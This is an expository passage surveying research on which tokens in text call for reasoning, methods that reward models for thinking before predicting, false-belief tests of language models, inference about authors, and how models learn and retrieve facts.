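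They tested the trained model on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The model had not been trained on either test and had to answer without writing out a solution.

| Text used for the extra training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| C4 (general web pages) | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| OpenWebMath (technical web pages) | 10.9% | 47.2% |

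Zelikman and colleagues had chosen OpenWebMath because they expected more of its tokens to benefit from reasoning, and the results fit that expectation.

### Where the thoughts helped

On average, the model's thoughts hardly improved its predictions. Most tokens were unaffected, but a small fraction of difficult ones became much easier to predict. Zelikman and colleagues suspect that extra thought makes little or no difference to most passages of most online text. For example, a well-trained model already predicts "ing" after "the person is run-".

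If few tokens need an inference, as in the one-in-10,000 calculation, the average gain should be small. But some of the larger gains on hard-to-predict tokens would appear even if the thoughts were useless. Surprisal can't fall below zero, so a token at 0.1 bits can improve far less than one at 10 bits. And if thoughts only changed the predictions at random, the tokens that the model had predicted worst would still tend to improve. The higher test scores are better evidence that some of the thoughts helped.

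In one of the published examples, a web page explains how to make magnesium nitride. After "magnesium nitride can be", the model generates a thought that begins the equation for the reaction, starting with magnesium and nitrogen. This thought made the page's next words, "formed by heating the metal", easier to predict. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this to the model recalling that the process starts with magnesium. However, the page had already given the equation, and the thought contains the word "forms", so it may have helped simply by repeating the right words just before the model had to predict them.

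In another example, a page about proofs says that one of two steps tends to be the "trickiest for students". Beforehand, the model had generated the thought that this step is "the more difficult", which is closer to a rough draft of the next few words than to an inference. In a longer passage, Zelikman and colleagues found that thoughts helped most where recalling something was useful, such as the name of a theorem or how the next step of a proof begins.

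### Rewarding a correct guess

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, let the model reason for much longer, up to about 8,000 tokens per prediction. The model reasons about how a text will continue, then gives one answer. It gets a reward of 1 if the answer matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise.

This would waste a lot of computation on easy tokens, so Dong and colleagues first filtered the text, which consisted of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. They had a small model with 1.5 billion parameters predict each token and calculated the entropy of its prediction. Entropy is the average surprisal expected under the model's own probabilities, so it is high where the model is unsure. They kept only the high-entropy positions. Unlike the excess loss used for Rho-1, this filter isn't designed to separate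 what a model could learn from what nobody could predict, so it can keep the result of a die roll as well as the answer to a sum.

Before this training, the 14-billion-parameter model had already learned how to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table shows how often it predicted the next token correctly in held-out solutions. Each group seems to include the harder groups below it.

| Entropy of the prediction | No reasoning | Reasoning, before training | Reasoning, after training |
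|---|---|---|---|
| Over 0.5 ("easy") | 41.6% | 3.3% | 45.1% |
| Over 1.0 ("medium") | 29.5% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| Over 1.5 ("hard") | 20.4% | 1.4% | 23.8% |

Before training, reasoning made the model's predictions far worse, even though it could already solve mathematics problems. Part of the difficulty was probably that the model has to work out where a token ends and whether it starts with a space, which was also hard for human players in the guessing game. It considers this in one of its thoughts. Clearer instructions raised its accuracy, but only to about 6%.

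After training, reasoning raised accuracy by 3.3 to 4.1 percentage points in every difficulty group. The gain was no larger on the hardest tokens, where reasoning corrected about 4% of the model's errors, compared with 6% in the easy group. This makes sense if many of the hardest tokens are open choices that reasoning can't settle. Some of the gain may come from practice on the training solutions rather than from reasoning. The comparison can't rule this out because it didn't include a model trained on the same solutions by ordinary next-token prediction.

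The model also sometimes reasons about writers' habits instead of mathematics. In one example, a lesson on the length of vectors reaches the words "go over some", and the model compares "examples", "steps" and "methods" by reasoning about what educational texts usually say at this point. This can improve a prediction, but "steps" and "examples" would both have been good choices.

A reward for exact matches gives no credit for a paraphrase. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) describes a method that also favours uncertain positions, but has the model write several tokens from each one. The method then compares the model's internal states for its own continuation with those for the real one, which may give a paraphrase some credit.

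### Rewarding the fall in surprisal

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, made the fall in surprisal itself the reward:

reward = log q(next token | context and thought) − log q′(next token | context)

Here q′ comes from a slightly older average of the same model, which predicts without generating a thought first. If a thought raises the probability of the next token from 1/8 to 1/2, the reward is 2 bits. A thought that makes the prediction worse gets a negative reward. The method needs no filter for easy tokens, because a thought about an easy token gets almost no reward. To save computation, training used one randomly chosen token in each document.

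| Model | Without RLP | With RLP | Without RLP, after post-training | With RLP, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 30.3% | 36.0% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano, 12 billion parameters | 42.8% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 68.1% |

These are average scores on mathematics and science tests. A third model, with 14 billion parameters, improved from 60.7% to 65.0%. For the smallest model, ordinary training on the same text raised the score only to 30.9%, so the additional text doesn't explain the gain. RLP's advantage for the 12-billion-parameter model shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after both versions had the same post-training. Post-training could therefore also provide most of what that model gained from RLP, perhaps including the habit of thinking before answering.

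With the same amount of computation, RLP scored 42.9% and the method of Dong and colleagues scored 35.7%. RLP also improved the smallest model almost as much with questions and answers from ordinary web pages as with text chosen for its reasoning. But questions and answers probably depend on inference more often than most web text does, and we can't tell from the test scores which tokens earned the rewards.

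### Choosing words from detective stories

Before any training, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025, *BOW*) tried to select the words that call for reasoning. They used 178 short murder mysteries, the kind of text in Sutskever's example. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini discarded function words, words that follow from grammar or other surface cues, and words that a reader could explain without background knowledge or a broader grasp of the story. About 45,000 words remained.

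The stories had at most 2,048 tokens each, or about 365,000 in total, so GPT-4.1-mini must have kept at least one word in eight, a far larger share than one in 10,000. But mysteries are unusual texts, and the instructions would allow many words that depend on general knowledge. The selection also relies on a language model's judgment, and no one measured whether reasoning lowered the surprisal of those words.

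During training, one model writes about what the next word could be, without seeing it. A second model, the judge, reads this reasoning and predicts the word. The first model's reward is the probability the judge gives the correct word, minus a penalty if the judge's prediction differs too much from the one it makes when it reads the story directly. The penalty discourages reasoning that leads the judge to put all its probability on one or two words.

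In Shen and colleagues' illustration, the text is "I like fruits a lot, so for lunch, I ate two", and the next word is "pears". The first model reasons that the word must be a fruit, and one large enough that two would make a lunch. The judge then gives "apple", "pear" and "banana" a probability of 0.2 each and "grape" only 0.01. The reasoning makes grapes unlikely but doesn't show which larger fruit the writer had in mind, so a word can keep much of its surprisal even when inference helps predict it. The reasoning also quotes the original sentence, so the judge isn't relying on the inference alone.

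After training to reason before predicting the selected words, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.3. When Shen and colleagues instead trained the models to predict those words directly, the averages fell by 7 and 31 points, respectively. Both models had already had post-training, and direct training on fiction probably damaged their ability to answer questions. The comparison therefore shows that the reasoning method did much less harm, but it is weaker evidence that the selected words taught the models to reason.

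### Uncertain tokens in a model's own reasoning

Researchers have also looked for important tokens in the solutions that models write during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a correct final answer.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of a model's prediction at each of more than a million tokens it had written. Half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, so the model was practically certain of them. A fifth had more than 0.672 nats, slightly less than the entropy of a fair coin flip. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often mark a choice of direction in the reasoning. The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical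 expressions.

They then trained three sizes of Qwen3 using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table shows the average score on six mathematics tests.

| Parameters | Training on all tokens | Training on the most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training the smallest model on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. So nearly all of the gain came from 20% of the tokens, and including the rest seemed to make the larger models' results worse.

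Work from 2026 suggests that entropy alone is a crude way to find these tokens. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, repeated the 20% rule with smaller and older models. Compared with training on all tokens, it lowered the average score by 0.5 and 0.7 points for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and raised it by 0.8 for one with 7 billion. They propose a measure that also depends on which token the model picked:

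relative surprisal index = 1 − (surprisal of the chosen token / entropy of the prediction)

If the model picks one of eight equally likely words, the surprisal equals the entropy and the index is 0. If it gives one word a probability of 99% but picks an alternative that has a probability of 1%, the surprisal is 82 times the entropy and the index is about −81. Lv and colleagues excluded such unlikely picks, along with very predictable tokens, by keeping only tokens with an index between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95.

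This improved the average score by 2 to 3 points at all three model sizes, but the upper limit was different for each size. With the limit that suited the 3-billion-parameter model, the other two gained only 0.5 and 0.1 points. An improvement is plausible, but its size depends a lot on the settings.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines what reinforcement learning changed by comparing a base model's predictions with those of its trained versions at the same points in the same solutions. The predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions after one training method and more than 98% after another. The team then let the base model write solutions but took the next token from a trained version wherever the two disagreed enough. For the second method, replacing about 38 tokens per solution, or 4%, raised the score on a set of competition problems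 from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained version. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained version's solutions removed the gain.

This is stronger evidence than the training experiments because only those few choices change. But the first method also changed some predictions that the base model was confident about, which an entropy filter would miss. The word "the" was among the most common tokens where the two models disagreed, although they agreed on most occurrences of it. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) likewise proposes finding important tokens by how much predictions diverge, because high entropy mainly reflects uncertainty and doesn't indicate which direction is worth exploring.

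### Why hard tokens in a corpus are different

When a model writes its own text, it draws each token from its own predictions, so the true distribution p is the model's distribution q. All of the surprisal is therefore irreducible. The average gradient q(i) − p(i) is zero, so next-token training on this text would teach the model nothing on average.

Reinforcement learning can still teach it something, because the reward depends on where each choice leads. Let s(i) be the share of solutions that turn out correct when the model picks token i at a certain point, and s̄ the average over all the tokens it might pick there. In the simplest form of this training, the average push on the token's logit is

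q(i) × [s(i) − s̄]

Suppose a model is equally likely to start with "factor" or "expand", and its solutions are correct 60% of the time after "factor" and 20% after "expand". The average is 40%, so the push is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +0.1 on "factor" and 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.1 on "expand". Later, the model has written "7 − 3 =" and gives "4" a probability of 0.999. A wrong number here would ruin the solution, while "4" leads to a correct answer 60% of the time. The push on "4" is still only about 0.0006, about 170 times smaller than the push on "factor", because the model almost never gets this token wrong.

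*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a general version of this argument. If the model was almost certain of a token, finding out whether the solution was correct can't, on average, reveal much about that choice. A low-entropy token can therefore be essential to the answer and still receive very little of the training signal.

So high entropy in a model's own solutions indicates a decision about what to do next, while high surprisal in a corpus means the model didn't predict what someone else wrote. The answer "four" in the bus sentence is hard to predict because the writer left out the subtraction, but it is easy if the model has just written the subtraction itself. A human writer's choice between "thus" and "so" at the start of a sentence may be hard to predict even though it makes no difference to the argument. We therefore can't use the finding that 20% of tokens carry most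 of the gain in reinforcement learning to estimate how many tokens on a web page need an inference.

### Recalled facts and silent inference

A thought may make a token easier to predict without containing any reasoning. For example, writing down what a passage is about can help the model recall the name of a theorem. In the examples used for the reading studies, a thought could help with "Carrington" as well as with the name of a culprit. To separate recall from reasoning, researchers could compare the model's own thoughts with thoughts that only list relevant facts, without the steps that connect them.

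A thought also gives the model more computation before it predicts. Sachin Goyal and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving models meaningless "pause" tokens before they answered. According to Zelikman and colleagues, the pause tokens raised a model's score on CommonsenseQA only from 26.9% to 28.8% and lowered it on GSM8K. The content of a thought therefore seems to matter, although the two studies used different models and training.

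A prediction can also depend on an inference without getting easier when the model writes a thought first. For example, a capable model may already subtract three from seven while it processes the bus sentence. Zelikman and colleagues make the same point about an ideal predictor, which would gain nothing from thoughts because its predictions would already be as good as possible. The tokens that get easier are those that require an inference the model can carry out in writing but not yet without it, and this group changes as models improve. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies the idea of Dong and colleagues to models that run the same layers several times before each prediction, which lets them take additional steps without writing them out.

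For the same reason, these experiments don't measure how strongly ordinary next-token training rewards reasoning. RLP, for example, adjusts a model only through the words of its thoughts. The model can learn to write a useful subtraction before "four" without getting any better at predicting "four" directly. Ordinary training rewards only the direct prediction, because the model has no chance to write the subtraction first.

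## Predicting words that depend on what someone believes or intends

Some words are hard to predict without working out what a person believes. Psychologists test this ability, part of what they call theory of mind, with false-belief stories. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is at the playground. They asked the children where Maxi would look for it. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds.

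Such a story is also a convenient test of next-token training, because the inference affects one word and the model has to predict that word without writing out any reasoning first.

### Where Sean will look for the book

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote 12 new stories of this kind. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and Anna moves the book to a basket while he is away. Sean comes back, and the last sentence begins "Sean thinks the book is in the". A model that tracks only the book's location will give "basket" a higher probability than "box", while one that takes account of what Sean saw will do the reverse. In a matching version, Sean watches Anna move the book, so "basket" is correct.

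The test compares the surprisal of the two words:

log₂ [q(box) / q(basket)] = surprisal of "basket" − surprisal of "box"

If the model gives "box" a probability of 1/2 and "basket" 1/16, the surprisals are 1 and 4 bits, and the 3-bit difference counts as answering "box". Both are common words, like the "she" in the ice cream sentence, and each story mentions both places twice. Trott and colleagues also varied which place was mentioned first, which was mentioned last, and whether the final sentence stated a belief ("Sean thinks the book is in the") or only implied one ("Sean goes to get the book from the"). This gave 16 versions of each story, or 192 passages in total.

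GPT-3 chose the right word 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%. But OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions. When the models had to produce the word themselves, this version scored 73.4% and the original base model only 60.4%, so training on text prediction alone achieved less than the 74.5% suggests. Trott and colleagues calculated the human score after excluding almost half of their 1,156 participants, most of them for wrong answers about where the object really was. Among everyone who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The higher figure is probably fairer, because most of the wrong answers about the object's real location named neither place, which suggests that those participants weren't paying attention.

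Trott and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3's probabilities could account for people's answers. A regression on those probabilities predicted the answers much better when it also included whether the character had seen the move. People therefore responded to that fact more strongly than GPT-3 did. They concluded that people rely on something besides the statistics of language, or at least besides those GPT-3 had learned.

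### What base models learn about "thinks"

Newer open models have given broadly similar results. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, some base and some post-trained, on the same stories. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models, 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points. Across all the models, when the character had missed the move, the relative surprisal of the two places shifted by an average of 1.5 (presumably in nats), which multiplies the odds of the original place over the new one by about 4.5.

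The sample left out the leading closed models, which may well do better. The results are evidence about what small and medium-sized models learn from text prediction, which is the more relevant question here.

Average accuracy also hides a shortcut. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the main stage of pretraining, after checking that the stories weren't in the training text. Their accuracy figures imply that the models favoured the original place this often:

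| Parameters | "Thinks", character missed the move | "Thinks", character saw it | "Goes to get", character missed the move | "Goes to get", character saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

A perfect predictor would favour the original place every time the character missed the move and never when the character saw it, a gap of 100 percentage points. The 13-billion-parameter model gets 94% of the standard false-belief questions right, but after "thinks" it favours the original place almost as often when the character saw the move as when the character missed it. After "goes to get", the gap is 44 points, so what the character saw has some effect on the model's predictions. In the largest model, the gap is 33 points after "thinks" and 58 points after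 "goes to get".

The shortcut reflects how people write. If everyone agrees that the book is in the basket, a writer will usually say that Sean knows it is there, so "thinks" suggests that he may be wrong. Next-token training therefore rewards a model for linking "thinks" with mistaken beliefs. People make the same link, and Trott and colleagues found that it affected people's answers about as much as it affected a typical model's.

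Kouwenhoven and colleagues confirmed that the wording drives the answers. They took the average difference between a model's internal states on the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions, then added it to the model's internal states while it processed a "goes to get" story. This made the model favour the original place more often, whether or not that was correct.

Sensitivity to beliefs also comes late in training. OLMo 2 scored over 80% on a grammar test after 0.05% of its training text, but did better than chance on false-belief stories only after 12.5%. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) found in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* that both model size and the amount of training mattered. Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters stayed at chance after about 300 billion tokens of training, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 after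 4 trillion. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 learned to report where an object was at the start and end of the story before it improved on beliefs, as one would expect if tracking beliefs builds on tracking locations.

### Small changes to the stories

A model may also do well because it has met many similar stories. After Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 solved such tasks about as well as nine-year-olds, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details that ought to change the answer. In the original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with the label "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 got this right, but it gave nearly the same answer when she had every reason to know better or no way to use the label:

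| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" after "She believes that the bag is full of" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In the version with the friend, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 2%. If a real text had continued with "popcorn", the model's loss on that word would have been 5.6 bits, nearly all of it avoidable.

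The wording of the last sentence affected the prediction here too. When the bag was transparent and that sentence began "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 correctly favoured "popcorn", giving it a probability of 58%. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container can recognise what is in it, so such errors don't always concern beliefs.

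Ullman also asked GPT-3.5 about the character who had moved the object. Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, yet the model gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking that the cat was still in the basket. Rivière and colleagues found a similar error in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. After "thinks", it favoured the original place even for the person who had just moved the object. It was more likely to make this mistake when the other character had not seen the move, as if it had mixed up the two characters' knowledge.

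The overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched people on standard false-belief tasks but sometimes failed reworded ones. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and far more capable models have appeared since, so these failures are weak evidence about the best current models' abilities.

Ullman argues that one telling failure should count for more than many successes. If a program gives 25 for 5 × 5 but can't multiply 213 by 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. His argument is a good reason not to credit GPT-3.5 with a general understanding of beliefs. But training rewards whatever works on the texts people actually write, so a shortcut that fails only when the bag is transparent adds very little to the average loss.

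### How models keep track of who believes what

Some models do have a systematic method, at least for simple stories. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied three models with post-training, mainly a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and the model has to answer what one of them believes a container holds. The method has three steps:

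1. The model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, first or second. It stores the labels for Bob and his container alongside the word "beer", and those for Carla and hers alongside "coffee".
2. When a question mentions Carla and her container, the model looks back for the drink stored with the same two labels. This gives it the drink's position in the story, "second", but not yet the word.
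3. The model then looks up the word in that position, "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying internal states from a second story into the original. The second story had new drinks and listed the characters and containers in the opposite order, and its correct answer was "tea". Copying the last token's state from a late layer changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying it from a middle layer changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the middle layer holds only the position "first", which the model then looks up in the original story. If the text states that one character can see the other, the model uses a further lookup to add what the observed character did.

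These results come from 80 simple stories about which the model had answered questions correctly, though Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in a separate set of stories. The same kind of lookup could help with any text that links people to things, such as who ordered which dish, so training could reward it far more often than false beliefs occur. Michaud and colleagues propose that models learn the most frequently used skills first. If so, the lookup's wider use would help explain how a model can learn to track beliefs even though few texts depend on them.

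### The author as someone to infer

Nearly all texts have an author, though most have no character like Sean. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting text rewards a model for inferring what the author believes and wants. People write to achieve something, and their beliefs shape how they go about it. Documents in the training data contradict one another, but each one is usually fairly consistent. If an essay claims that turnips are sentient, for example, a good predictor has to work out what else a person with that belief would say, even if few people hold it.

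Andreas demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, a third believed another set, B, and the rest believed both. Each article listed ten statements that its author believed, without naming the author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles. A simple classifier could then identify an author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A, 89% of its output was A statements.

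One can work out the reward for this if A and B are equally large and don't overlap. An author of type A always picks from A, while one who believes both does so half the time. Each A statement therefore doubles the odds that the author is of type A, and after four in a row they are 16 to 1. The probability that the next statement also comes from A is then

16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2 = 33/34

so this part of the prediction costs only 0.04 bits. A model that ignores the author gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each and pays a full bit, and it does so at every later statement.

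Natural text provides some evidence as well. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the ratings. A single unit in the network distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. The network had learned something about the reviewers' attitudes by predicting their words, though recognising a favourable review is much easier than following a complicated plan. Andreas accepts that such experiments cover only narrow aspects of beliefs and goals, and whether a model that represents goals has any of its own is a separate question.

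### Small savings on many common words

An author's attitude affects many more words than Sean's belief does. After "The colour is nice", a disappointed reviewer is likely to continue with "but" and a satisfied one with "and". If recognising the disappointment raises the probability of "but" from 1/4 to 1/2, it reduces the loss by 1 bit on one of the most common words in English. The loss on most words in the review will fall much less. But a reduction of 0.02 bits on each of 150 words adds up to 3 bits, the same as raising the probability of "box" from 1/8 to 1 in the story about Sean.

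Training rewards the two inferences equally, but a search for tokens with a large drop in surprisal would find only "box". This suggests that the pressure to model people doesn't come from just a small set of tokens. Some of it may, as with the culprit's name in a detective novel, but the rest comes in small amounts from many words that reflect tone, stance and topic.

Studies of authorship support part of this. Segarra, Eisen and Ribeiro (2014), in *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks*, identified authors by which function words tend to occur near each other, so even words like "the" and "of" carry information about who is writing. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) found that function words were among the most useful features for recognising the same person across blogs, tweets and Reddit comments, but were far from enough by themselves. Function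 words also reveal habits more than intentions, since frequent use of "however" can help identify an author without revealing anything about the author's goals.

Information about the author lowers the loss. *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models* (2019) reports lower perplexity for models that take the author into account. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, describe a method in which a model predicts each word from the author's earlier texts as well as the current one. In earlier work, this lowered the perplexity of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it improved results on eight other tasks, such as judging an author's stance from a tweet. But earlier texts also reveal an author's favourite subjects, names and phrases, so the gains can't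 all come from beliefs and goals.

These comparisons may also miss much of what a model infers about an author, because the model can infer it from the current text alone. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) found, with a much older kind of model, that information about who wrote a scientific paper helped mainly when the model had been given few of the paper's words.

It is also debatable how much of this is inference about a person. After several complaints, a model could raise the probability of "but" simply because negative words tend to occur together. The loss would fall by the same amount whether the model represents an unhappy customer or just a run of negative words.

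### Measuring the share of the loss

None of these studies measures how much of the loss on ordinary text depends on what people believe or intend. The false-belief passages show that some words depend on what someone believes, but researchers wrote those passages to test this, and the studies of authors don't separate intentions from everything else that distinguishes one writer from another.

The method behind the false-belief test could be extended to ordinary text. Researchers would take a random sample of passages, change a sentence that affects what someone knows or wants, and record the surprisal of every later token in the original continuation. Any change to a text can disturb a model's predictions, so they would also need a control edit of about the same size that leaves beliefs and goals alone. In Sean's story, the belief edit would have him watch Anna move the book, and the control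 edit would have him fetch a drink instead of something to eat. For each later token,

belief effect = surprisal after the belief edit − surprisal after the control edit

Adding up these effects and dividing by the total surprisal of the sample would give their size relative to the loss.

The measured effect of an edit depends heavily on whether it removes information or reverses it. Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 0.9 when the story makes clear that Sean missed the move, 0.5 when it leaves this open and 0.1 when he watched. Removing the information raises the surprisal of "box" by 0.85 bits, but reversing it raises it by 3.2 bits, because the model now assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. Removal is the better measure of how much the information helped prediction. It can still underestimate this in natural text, where several sentences may imply the same belief and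 a model can infer it from those that remain.

An author's own intentions are harder to edit because often no single sentence expresses them. Researchers could instead put an earlier text by the same author before the passage, then replace it with a text on the same subject by an author who holds a different view. To measure how much of the effect falls on common words, they could use a technique from *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), which trained a separate model on each author's work, then repeated the training with all the content words replaced by a marker.

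The result would show how much a model already gains from such information, not how much it still has to learn.

The same data could show whether the reward is concentrated in a few tokens, as it is in the false-belief stories. This would be the case if, for example, 1% of the tokens accounted for most of the total effect. Researchers would have to choose that 1% with one model and measure the effects with another, trained from a different random start. Otherwise they would partly be selecting tokens whose surprisal had changed by chance, and the reward would look more concentrated than it is.

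## What the distribution of loss implies for factual knowledge

Knowing a fact usually helps a model predict only one or two tokens, whereas an author's attitude slightly changes the probability of many words. In "Dante was born in Florence", knowing the city lowers the surprisal of "Florence" and almost no other word. The names of people, places and theorems tend to be rare words, so rare words account for much of the loss that a model could remove by knowing more facts. Dates are an exception, since their tokens are often common. A fact itself recurs far less often than the word that completes it. "Florence", for example, appears in many sentences that have nothing to do with Dante's birth.

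### How much a fact is worth

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses the example of an institution's founding year. A model can't infer the exact year from other facts, so it has to store it. A year between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible values, so storing it takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits. Earlier research that Li cites suggests that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the year takes up about 4.5 parameters.

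Suppose the training text states the year n times, and a model that has stored it saves 9 bits each time. The saving is then

9n bits / 4.5 parameters = 2n bits per parameter

A 20-bit fact would save more each time it recurs but would also take up more parameters, so the saving per parameter would again be 2n bits. If storage space were the only constraint, the facts most worth learning would be those that recur most often, however surprising each one is.

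The same calculation favours general procedures such as subtraction, which help with far more texts than one institution's founding year does.

### How often a model has to read a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents.

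People given the relevant text did best on the questions with few documents, so those questions weren't harder in themselves. But the document counts overstate how many times a model needs to read a fact, because in a manual check only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question.

Later work measured the effects of frequency and model size together. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, this formula explained 60% of the variation in the scores:

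quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten times as many parameters added about 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four model families, and ten times as many works added about 0.08. But a topic with more works also has more real references that a model could give, so S doesn't measure how often each one appeared in the model's training data.

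*LMEnt* (2025) found that a fact's frequency doesn't by itself determine whether a model learns or forgets it, and that the stage of training at which the fact first appears may also matter. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment with invented facts in which each exposure added a little knowledge that then decayed. A model may therefore partly forget a rare fact before it appears again in training.

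The average loss is a poor measure of whether a model is learning such facts. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models in 16-bit and 4-bit precision on biographies of invented people, each of whom appeared between 1 and 256 times. The final losses differed by only 0.5%, but the 4-bit model needed 1.32 times as many exposures to recall facts equally well. Its loss on the tokens that stated the facts was 0.32 nats higher when every fact counted equally, but only 0.04 nats higher when each fact was weighted by how often it appeared. Half of those tokens were about the people who appeared 256 times, whose facts both models had already learned.

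### Learning to look facts up

A model has to learn how to retrieve facts as well as store them. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also used invented biographies, and followed the loss on the tokens that gave a person's birthplace, employer and so on. It fell in three phases:

1. The network learned how common each answer was overall, such as which cities appeared most often.
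2. The loss stayed on a plateau, at the level of an ideal predictor that knows nothing about any individual. The plateau lasted almost twice as long when there were twice as many people.
3. The network gradually learned the facts about each person.

During the plateau, the network was learning to use the person's name when predicting the answer. A network uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new network the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. They also shortened the plateau by making some people appear much more often than others in the training data, although the network then learned more slowly about the rare ones. A model can therefore learn a method of retrieval from frequent facts and then use it for rare ones.

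*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports a similar transfer. Models first practised either answering requests about currencies or giving wrong answers to requests about capitals. They then read statements about a new set of capitals. Both kinds of practice made them much better at retrieving the new capitals.

Larger models still have trouble with retrieval. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the passage that originally led up to it. For the fact to count as known, the model also had to answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first.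 Obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be encoded than popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points.

We would expect this from next-token training, which rewards a model for supplying a fact in the kind of passage where people write it. A rare fact appears in few such passages, so the model gets little practice at retrieving it in other ways. Some of the facts counted as encoded may be informed guesses, because the passages averaged more than 100 words and could contain hints. Calderon and colleagues did try to exclude facts that a model could guess.

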